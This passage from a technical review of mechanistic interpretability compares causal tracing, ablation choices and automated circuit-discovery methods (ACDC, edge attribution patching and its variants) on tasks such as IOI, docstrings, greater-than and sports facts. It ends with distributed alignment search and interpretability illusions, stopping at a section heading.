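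These results show that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but they don't show that it misdescribes the unedited model. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing informative about where MLP activations carry factual information. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model has accumulated at others. This would fit Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. Alternatively, an edit might work through a dormant pathway, a route to the output that normal inputs do not use.

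The results do weaken the use of successful edits as evidence for a location. Wang and Veitch (2025) make this point more generally in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found a case where edits at random locations changed the model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

### What later experiments support

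The best-supported part of the original localisation is that the model processes the subject in its early and middle layers before later layers use the result. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested this without noise in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They ran 2,000 prompts on each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each prompt, they copied the subject's activations from one layer into all later layers, which stopped further processing at those tokens. The earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the right answer was, on average, layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. This is earlier, relative to model depth, than the peak at layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. But the two methods measure different things, since the first layer with enough information need not be the one where restoration helps most.

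Hochman and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of layers that the model needs. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the subject's activations through only some of the layers and filled the skipped ones with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. They started from the token vectors and skipped as many layers as possible at each step. The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial token vectors as the first step. A single layer was rarely enough, which agrees with the negligible single-layer MLP effects that Meng and colleagues found. Layer skipping, which the paper emphasises, was much more common in Qwen (79 per cent of paths) than in Llama (33 per cent).

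For more than 80 per cent of the prompts in each model, a search that allowed later layers found a second path. These alternative paths ended at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. The averages rose to 17.7 and 20.9 when Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the subject's own earlier activations instead of those for another person. The primary paths ended at almost the same depth with either replacement, but the search limited how late they could end. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use the alternative paths in normal runs.

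They propose that edits can succeed at any stage the subject's representation has to pass through, even if the fact is stored elsewhere or spread over several layers. Their experiments replaced whole layers at all of the subject's tokens, so the results support the early-to-middle location but don't test whether MLP layers or the last subject token play a special role.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including some masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. All four had an early-to-middle site at the last subject token, carried mainly by MLP layers, though it was weaker in the masked diffusion models. Disabling MLP layers identified the same site, so the result does not depend on restoration alone.

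*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) also reports the early MLP pattern in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, however, restoring early attention layers had the larger effect. Freezing those attention layers at their corrupted values hardly reduced the recovery, while freezing early MLP layers in GPT and LLaMA reduced it substantially. Choe and colleagues concluded that freezing had failed to suppress the attention layers. They then zeroed the outputs of five layers at a time and took the results as confirmation that early attention matters more in the Qwen-based models. Alternatively, the restored attention outputs may be sufficient to bring back the answer, but the model may have other ways to reach it. All of their restoration experiments used noise, so the difference between the model families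 might also change if the subject were replaced instead.

The choice of facts matters too, because a model can complete a factual sentence correctly without remembering the fact. For example, it might guess that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 facts behind the original conclusion and judged that the model probably relied on such shortcuts for 510 of them. They then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text, and traced them in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models.

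Causal tracing again identified the middle MLP layers as critical for exact recall. For shortcuts and guesses, the critical MLP layers were late ones at the last token of the prompt. Averaging over all correct answers therefore mixes different processes, but the original result held without the doubtful cases. The middle MLP layers also mattered for ordinary Wikipedia sentences that began with a subject but did not go on to state a fact, so their importance in causal tracing is not specific to factual recall. However, a separate analysis of how information moves between tokens did distinguish recall from ordinary text.

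## Circuits for docstrings, sports facts, number comparison and compiled programs

Two ablations can make different parts of a trained model look responsible for a behaviour, and researchers have no known algorithm to check the results against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer without training, so the transformer's algorithm is known. Operations on one token at a time become MLP layers, and operations that combine information from several tokens become attention heads. Each variable in the program gets its own directions in the residual stream.

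### The X-Proportion program

One of these programs, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program has three steps:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is "x" and with 0 otherwise.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

In the compiled model, an MLP layer carries out step 1 and a single attention head carries out steps 2 and 3. The head gets the marks from the MLP layer and the token positions through a direct connection from the input. This connection also carries the tokens themselves, which the head does not use.

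The direct connection is necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling from another prompt of the same length. Resampling changes nothing because both prompts have the same positions, so the head attends to the same tokens as before and every output stays correct. Zero ablation removes the head's position information. The head would then attend equally to the four tokens and to the start marker that Tracr puts before them, and output 2/5 everywhere.

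Miller and colleagues used this example to explain some poor results that Conmy and colleagues had reported for X-Proportion and a second program, which reverses a list. The reference circuits contained the edges that the model needs under zero ablation, but the main searches resampled activations from corrupted inputs. The table shows how well ACDC, the edge-cutting search, recovered the reference circuits, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

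| Ablation behind the reference circuit | Ablation in the search | X-Proportion | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | resample | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| Zero | zero | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | resample | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows come from Conmy and colleagues. For the last row, Miller and colleagues still used resampling in the search, but removed from the reference circuits the edges that resampling makes unnecessary. Two other search methods, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring, then also recovered both circuits perfectly. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each component.

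Miller and colleagues had also corrected a separate problem with those two methods. Both had originally rated whole components, and Conmy and colleagues then kept every edge between two highly rated components. Two components can both be important while the edge between them is not, and no threshold that keeps both components can remove that edge. Miller and colleagues made both methods rate edges directly, whereas ACDC had worked on edges from the start. The two methods' improvement therefore can't all be attributed to the matching ablation.

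Constant positions may not fully explain ACDC's low scores either. Conmy and colleagues say they randomised the position vectors in the corrupted runs because otherwise their search found none of the components that depend only on position. If they did this in the runs that scored 0.679 and 0.200, resampling changed the positions the head received, so something else must have lowered the scores.

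### A different mechanism or a different task

Miller and colleagues use X-Proportion to support their view that prompts alone don't define a correct circuit. But the program's two circuits both fit the same three-step mechanism, and anyone who has read the program can predict which edges each ablation will keep. The zero-ablation circuit includes everything the model needs to compute the proportions, while the resampling circuit includes only the connections whose contents vary between prompts. Comparing the two is informative, because an edge that matters under zero ablation but not under resampling probably carries something constant.

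This conclusion is harder to draw about a trained model. Without the program, a researcher can't tell whether an edge matters under zero ablation because it carries a constant or because the zeros disrupted later layers in some unrelated way. Tracr models avoid much of this disruption, since they have no layer normalisation and keep their variables in separate directions. Lindner and colleagues warn that compiled models are simpler than trained ones, and that success on them should be a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, not a full validation.

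### The docstring circuit

A docstring is the text inside a Python function that describes what the function does, often with one line per argument. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studied how a small model without MLP layers predicts the next argument name. If the function takes the arguments "state", "size" and "shape", and the docstring has already described the first two, the model should continue with "shape".

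Heimersheim and Janiak cautioned that their circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance. It did much better by one measure, putting the right name first on 58 per cent of prompts, compared with 56 per cent for the full model. They got the 58 per cent by resampling whole heads at every token position, although they had described the circuit as edges between heads at particular positions.

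When Miller and colleagues tested the circuit's edges, it scored much higher with mean ablation than with resampling. They think Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit considerably less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had mean-ablated them. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions also greatly lowered the scores for both nodes and edges, which suggests that the model does important computation at other positions.

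The original description did not specify some of those positions, though. According to *Docstring official*, the documentation of the code that Miller and colleagues used, they handled this by including every position from the function's first argument to the docstring's third parameter line. This choice made the circuit larger, so it is unlikely to explain the low scores, but it means the circuit they tested was partly their interpretation of the original.

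Conmy and colleagues had already tested the docstring circuit by resampling, both as a set of heads and as a set of edges. The table compares both versions with circuits that ACDC found.

| Circuit | Edges | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Original heads, with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 | 0.83 |
| Original edges | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
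| ACDC, KL divergence, high threshold | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, low threshold | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| ACDC, logit difference | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Heimersheim and Janiak had thought these 37 edges were the most important, but they had no software to test them. ACDC found a circuit of almost the same size that performed equally badly, and it needed 98 edges to come close to the full model's logit difference. The original 37 edges therefore leave out connections that the model needs when the rest of it carries information from another prompt.

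ACDC's results matched the original choice of heads more closely. At the high threshold, ACDC kept five of the eight original heads and added head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak also added later. It left out head 1.2, which they had considered helpful but not essential, but included it in larger circuits. According to Conmy and colleagues, the other two omitted heads, 0.2 and 0.4, are not relevant on these prompts.

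Zero ablation gave a much worse docstring circuit. With logit difference as the metric and the threshold from the last row of the table, ACDC kept 177 edges instead of 98, yet the circuit's logit difference fell to −2.9.

### The sports facts circuit

In the docstring experiments, resampling may have lowered the scores partly by inserting argument names from the other prompt. This effect is easier to see in a task with only three possible answers, such as the one in a 2023 Google DeepMind study of how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The prompts gave one example ("Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf") and then asked about a football, baseball or basketball player.

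Miller and colleagues ablated all the edges outside the sports circuit and counted how often the right sport scored highest of the three. The circuit did far better under mean ablation than under resampling, where it got every prompt wrong. Ablating the whole model, which removes all information about the athlete, also gives 0 per cent under resampling, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model outputs that sport. Under mean ablation, it gives about 33 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among three sports.

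A circuit can carry useful information and still score 0 per cent under resampling. Suppose the circuit adds 2 to the logit of the athlete's sport and the rest of the model adds 3. For a football player, the full model gives football a lead of 5. Mean ablation over equal numbers of athletes from each of three sports makes the rest of the model add 1 to every sport, so football still wins by 3 to 1. Resampling from a baseball player instead makes the rest of the model add 3 to baseball, so baseball beats football by 3 to 2. The same happens on the other prompts, so the circuit scores 100 per cent under mean ablation and 0 per cent under resampling. If contributions add up, a circuit passes the resampling test only if it contributes more than the rest of the model does.

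The Google DeepMind team wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, as a step towards studying how it stores facts. They had not claimed to have found the full circuit, so the poor score does not contradict their work. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also ran the opposite test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. That destroyed performance with both replacement values, which supports the location the team had proposed.

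### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They added up the probabilities of the valid years and subtracted those of the invalid ones. The difference averaged 81.7 per cent.

In the corrupted prompts, the last two digits of the start year are changed to 01. A component that receives this input will raise the probability of every year after 01, including 02 to 32, which are wrong for the original prompt. As in the sports experiment, resampling therefore pushes the model towards wrong answers as well as removing information.

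Using path patching, Hanna and colleagues found attention heads in layers 5 to 9 that pass the start year to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers 8 to 11 use it to make later years more probable. When they gave corrupted input to every path outside the circuit, the probability difference was 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of the full model's. When they corrupted the input only inside the circuit, it fell to −36.6 per cent. The circuit thus passed the kind of test that the sports circuit failed. Unlike the IOI and docstring circuits, it was tested at the level of paths from the start.

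Hanna and colleagues also measured how sharply the output changes at the start year by subtracting the probability of the year just before it from that of the year just after. The difference was 6 per cent for the model and 8 per cent for the circuit, so the circuit separates valid from invalid years more sharply at the boundary, even though it does worse overall.

The circuit also worked on other prompts. It recovered 98.8 per cent of performance on sentences saying that an event "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for the two digits that vary, and 88.9 per cent on price ranges. On a list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8 per cent, but adding MLP layer 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3 per cent. GPT-2 also uses the circuit when the prompt gives the end year and asks for the start year, and so wrongly predicts a later year.

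The explanation of how the circuit represents years has weaker support. The inputs to the MLP layers were ordered by start year, which might help the model compare numbers. But ablating the dimensions that showed this order made little difference to performance. Removing all linearly decodable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent.

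Conmy and colleagues tested their search methods on the greater-than circuit. Their version had 262 edges, after they left out many early connections that would otherwise have made up more than half of the total. In one run, ACDC found all five types of component and selected 68 edges, all among the 262. Those 68 edges are only about a quarter of the reference circuit, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the result as automatically rediscovering the complete circuit.

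That run also used a single threshold. Over the whole range of thresholds, agreement with the reference circuit depended on the metric, the replacement value and the search method.

| Search method | KL divergence, resample | KL divergence, zero | Probability difference, resample | Probability difference, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.461 | 0.491 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.812 | 0.639 |
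| Head importance scoring | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.706 |

ACDC dropped to about chance with probability difference as the metric, even though its successful run had used that metric. Subnetwork probing did equally well with either metric under resampling, but much worse than chance with KL divergence and zero ablation. Head importance scoring gave the same results for both replacement values, which is surprising because its formula depends on the value.

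These scores measure how well each search recovers a fixed list of edges, so a low score may reflect a problem with the search rather than the list. Conmy and colleagues also tested the circuit directly on 100 prompts. Its probability difference was 72 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the model. This was close to the original result, even though they had left out many early connections. The second implementation therefore supported Hanna and colleagues' central claim that these heads and late MLP layers are mostly sufficient for the comparison. But both tests replaced activations with values from prompts whose start year ended in 01, so they don't show how the circuit would score under mean or zero ablation.

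## What changes and what recurs when an automated circuit search is repeated

A circuit found with mean ablation will usually differ from one found with zero ablation. This difference reflects the ablations only if it is larger than the difference between two searches that use the same ablation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers rarely report how much their circuits vary.

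Studies that repeat a search usually measure agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index can look low even if most of each circuit recurs. For example, two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67.

### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

The ACDC algorithm tests edges one at a time, which is slow in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge between a sender and a receiver,

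score = (a′ − a) · g.

Here a is the sender's output on the clean prompt, a′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt. The loss is the negative of a performance measure, such as the logit difference. The score would equal the true effect of patching the edge if the loss changed linearly between the two activations. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

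EAP's linear approximation can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports only a weak correlation between EAP scores and true patching effects on the docstring task (R² = 0.27), with scores about twice as large as the true effects. Even so, EAP recovered the published circuits for three tasks better on average than ACDC.

EAP fails if the gradient is zero on the clean prompt. Suppose a measure rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the measure by 1, but EAP's score is zero because the gradient at 2 is zero. KL divergence always causes this problem because it is at its minimum before any intervention, so its gradient is zero there.

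Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts:

score = (a′ − a) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)/m.

The gradient gₖ is computed by running the model on the blended token vectors x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), where x and x′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. The experiments used m = 5. In the example, if the activation rises evenly, its values on the five blends are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 for the first two and 0 for the rest, so the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimated effect is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, close to the true value of 1.

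On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, and more faithful on many of them. Both methods found most of the components in the reference circuits, so Hanna and colleagues concluded that overlap can't replace a test of faithfulness.

### New prompts and new settings

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean with exact patching, but often exceeded the mean with EAP, so the approximation added noise to an effect that already varied.

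They then repeated EAP-IG searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model chooses a verb form to match a singular or plural noun. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
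|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset, with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same wider distribution | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than individual edges are to sampling noise. But the averages are only roughly comparable, because they didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. Sampling noise alone also wouldn't explain the gap between the first two rows, since two redrawn datasets should differ about as much as two fresh ones of the same size.

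They also compared mean ablation with resampling on the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the greater-than task, EAP-IG found 28 edges with mean ablation and 16 with resampling. The Jaccard index was 0.571, so all 16 edges were among the 28. That index is almost the same as the average for redrawn prompts, so changing the ablation may have altered the circuit no more than redrawing the prompts did. On subject-verb agreement, the two ablations gave nearly identical circuits, with an index of 0.96.

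Some other changes of method gave an overlap index below 0.1. But on IOI, all seven circuits in this comparison had 12 edges or fewer and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Low overlap between circuits that mostly fail to match the model is weak evidence that the model has many working circuits.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. They distinguish instability, which better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

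### Three kinds of variance and a new score

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish three kinds of variance. The first comes from resampling the prompts, the second comes from rephrasing them, and the third is the variation in faithfulness scores between single prompts. They propose a remedy only for the first.

EAP-IG gives every blend equal weight, even if the activation hardly changes there. Their method, CEAP, uses a score called conductance, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in the next step:

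score = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + gₖ₋₁(aₖ − aₖ₋₁).

Here k is the number of steps from the corrupted to the clean prompt. If the measure again stops rising at 1, but the activation goes through the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the gradients at the start of the four steps are 1, 1, 1 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies their average, 0.75, by the total change of 2 and gets 1.5. Conductance gives 1, the true effect. Wu and colleagues prove that when a measure is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by their true patching effects, while integrated gradients may not.

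Researchers tested CEAP and EAP-IG on three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP circuits overlapped with one another across these sets at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and were about as faithful. Some of the variation under resampling therefore comes from the scoring method rather than the model.

Variation from rephrasing the prompts was harder to address. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The paper argues that finding a single circuit that covers every wording of a task may be challenging, while the conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible. Training models with sparse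 weights increased the overlap between templates, but also between different tasks, so it didn't clearly produce a single circuit for each task.

Méloux and colleagues found high overlap between circuits when prompts were paraphrased, which is compatible with low overlap between templates. They averaged edge scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between templates, and they left out paraphrases of the subject-verb task. Low overlap between templates doesn't prove that the model computes the answer differently for each. But the difference mattered in one case from Wu and colleagues, where patching a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs on another.

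They consider the variance between single prompts largely harmless. On one prompt, a circuit's distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges but around 80 with more edges. Such extreme scores occurred when the full model hardly favoured either answer, which may also explain the outliers that Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts.

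### The order of the heads and the choice of names

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the IOI task in GPT-2 with a fixed threshold. They varied only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within a layer, which should have no meaning.

| Ablation | Average number of edges | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
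| Resample | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

The edges found in every run make up about half of an average resampling circuit but only 14 per cent of an average zero-ablation circuit. If a researcher ran each search once, many of the differences between the two circuits could come from the order of the heads. The difference in size is more reliable, because no resampling circuit can have more than 608 edges, while the zero-ablation circuits averaged 2,195.

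Chen and colleagues also ran EAP on IOI prompts that differed only in the names. The circuits overlapped less as the number of selected edges grew, which suggests that the highest-ranked edges were the most consistent across searches. For Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over the edges, stability depended on the training objective. The lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.34 when the mask was trained to match the model's whole output distribution, and 0.064 when it was trained only to get the right name.

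Chen and colleagues then deliberately searched for different circuits by penalizing edges that an earlier search had selected. This produced two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each always preferred the right name when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. They describe this overlap as close to chance, but even with the penalty it was about twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share.

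They conclude that several distinct mechanisms are active when the model runs normally. Their removal test makes it doubtful that these two circuits are independent. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, slightly below chance, even though 1,193 edges of the second circuit remained. Either the second circuit needs some of the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the other remaining edges interfere with it.

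A circuit that works alone may also solve the task in an unusual way. Chen and colleagues found one with three edges that scored the right name above the repeated one on 86.7 per cent of prompts. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of names it attends to. Nothing in this circuit directs the head's attention, so it probably attends across the sentence and suppresses the repeated name twice, once for each occurrence. That would favour the right answer without any S-inhibition heads or ordinary name movers.

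Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. A single chain can't explain this, because removing one edge would break the chain. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they found a good circuit for each name order separately but not for both together.

### Circuits for common and rare words

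Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits perform different functions. In their copying task, the input is a sequence followed by a repeat of its first five tokens, and the model has to predict the sixth. They drew the tokens from four word-frequency bands and from a mixture of all four, which made five conditions. For each condition, they ran ACDC on three fresh datasets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

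| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Benefit to other bands, as a share of benefit to own band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The word band had a statistically reliable but small effect on which edges ACDC selected. In the largest model, the index was 0.366 between searches on different bands and 0.385 between repeated searches on the same band. With only one search per band, the 0.366 might be mistaken for evidence of separate mechanisms.

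The last column shows the main test behind the claim of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands almost as much as on their own, which is evidence against their doing work specific to one band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The edges common to every condition included most of the connections between previous-token heads and induction heads that carry out copying.

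In another test, they copied the whole residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, and matching the bands made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism, because the patch worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer regardless of how the model reached it.

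A check of whether the method could detect separate mechanisms used small transformers trained to follow two rules. The models learned to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from a memorised table when given the other. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers. Pairs of circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for pairs from different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a clear separation in a small model, but it might miss subtler ones in a pretrained model.

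One result depended on the choice of ablation. With resampling, edges specific to a band helped their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than other bands, and the difference was significant in all five models. With mean ablation the difference was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it largely disappeared. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage to resampling. But zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, so there was little room for any advantage to appear.

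The conclusion from repeating the experiment on subject-verb agreement was more cautious. Pythia-410M had a significant advantage with resampling and no significant advantage with zero ablation, but a direct comparison of the two ablations found no significant difference (p = 0.22). Significance with only one ablation doesn't show that the two disagree, and this also applies to the copying task.

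### Circuits for different tasks

Circuits found for different tasks can seem more alike than circuits found by repeating a search on one task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo and colleagues compared GPT-2 medium's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) with its circuit for a task in which the model reads about several coloured objects and must name the colour of one. The two circuits shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads.

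That 78 per cent is not comparable with the overlap of edges, because two circuits can share every head but no edges. This happens if one connects head A to C and B to D, and the other connects A to D and B to C. Bayat Makou and colleagues also point out that the 78 per cent comes from one search per task, so there is no repeated search to compare it with. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) accepts their intervention results as evidence that tasks can share computational steps, but warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in another setting.

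### Separating redundancy from noise

Repeated searches can also find circuits with few edges in common when the mechanism is the same. Suppose the model sends the same signal along two edges and either one is enough. ACDC removes the first one it tests, because this barely changes the model's output, and then has to keep the other. With 10 indispensable edges and 20 such pairs, each circuit has 30 edges. If two searches each keep a random edge from every pair, their circuits will share about 20 of about 40 distinct edges, a Jaccard index of about 0.5. If they keep different edges from every pair, the index is 0.2, even though both circuits carry the same signals through the same steps.

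Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of variation: an unstable search, several equally good subgraphs, and independent routes in the model itself. They regard their results as direct evidence for the first two, but only as consistent with the third.

More prompts and better scores should reduce sampling noise, but they would not necessarily remove disagreements caused by the order of the heads, which can arise even if every search uses the same prompts. To show that the model has independent routes, a researcher would have to find that ablating either circuit alone leaves the behaviour intact and that ablating both destroys it.

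Bayat Makou and colleagues ablated their 75 copying circuits only one at a time. Each ablation lowered accuracy to below 0.5%, so the rest of the model never contained a complete second route for doing the task. The model may still have spare edges within a shared mechanism, as in the example with 20 pairs.

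## A direction for name position found in a layer the circuit does not use

Most of the searches so far replaced whole attention heads, whole MLP layers or the connections between them. But a head or layer can carry several pieces of information, and many researchers think that models represent each piece as a direction in the space of activations. To locate one piece, a researcher can patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers often train one to produce the output they want. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction trained this way can change GPT-2 small's answer on the IOI task from inside a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They called this an interpretability illusion, but the inventors of the training method replied that it was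 a discovery about the layer.

### Patching along one direction

Let a be a component's activation on the prompt that the model is processing, a′ its activation on another prompt, and v a vector of length 1. The dot product v · a is the activation's coordinate along v. Patching along v replaces this coordinate with the one from the other prompt:

patched activation = a + (v · a′ − v · a) v.

The patch leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For example, suppose a = (1, 2), a′ = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The coordinates along v are 2.2 and 3.0, so the patch adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to a and gives (1.48, 2.64). The second number was 2 on one prompt and 0 on the other. Patching along a direction can therefore create combinations that neither prompt produces, whereas patching the whole activation would have given (5, 0).

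The researcher patches a subspace with several dimensions the same way, by describing it with several perpendicular directions and replacing the coordinate along each.

### How distributed alignment search trains the direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes. In the IOI task, the variable can be the position of the repeated name, which is most of what the S-inhibition heads pass on to the name movers. The model's weights stay fixed, and the training adjusts only the direction:

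1. Pick a location in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 8 at the last token, and a random starting direction.
2. Take a pair of prompts, run the model on the first and patch the coordinate along the direction from the second.
3. Work out which name the model should give if the patch has transferred the position and nothing else.
4. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to raise that name's logit relative to the other name's, and repeat with new pairs.

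Suppose the first prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the second begins "Then, John and Mary" but is otherwise the same. The right answer to both is "Mary", which is the first name in the first prompt and the second name in the second. A successful patch should make the model answer the first prompt with its second name, "John". If the right answer comes first in both prompts, the patch should not change the model's answer from "Mary".

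DAS trains a rotation of the whole activation space and patches the first axis after the rotation, which keeps the direction's length at 1. The training objective depends only on the model's output, so it does not test whether the model uses the direction in a normal run.

### A disconnected direction added to a dormant one

A patch along v can change the output only if the coordinate along v differs between the two prompts and changing it affects later layers. A direction the model uses to carry the variable meets both conditions, but Makelov and colleagues showed that one direction can meet the first condition while an unrelated direction meets the second.

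The first direction, d, is causally disconnected, meaning that its coordinate varies with the prompt but no change along it can affect the output. The second, m, is dormant, meaning that a change along it could affect the output but its coordinate is about the same on every prompt. Let d and m be orthogonal unit vectors, and let v = (d + m)/√2.

If the two prompts differ by δ along d and by nothing along m, their coordinates along v differ by δ/√2. The patch therefore adds

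(δ/√2) v = (δ/2) d + (δ/2) m.

Later layers do not use the first term, which lies along d, but the second term changes the activation along m, which does affect them. If v is at an angle α to d, the change along m is δ cos α sin α, where δ is a difference along d that the model never uses. This change is largest at 45 degrees, when v is an equal mixture of d and m. Patching along d alone would have no effect because later layers do not use d, and patching along m alone would have none because there is no difference along m to copy.

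MLP layers can contain many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each layer computes 3,072 hidden activations at a token position, and an output matrix turns these into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, or three quarters, therefore have no effect on the layer's output. These dimensions form the matrix's nullspace, and the dimensions at right angles to them form its row space.

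### A network with three hidden units

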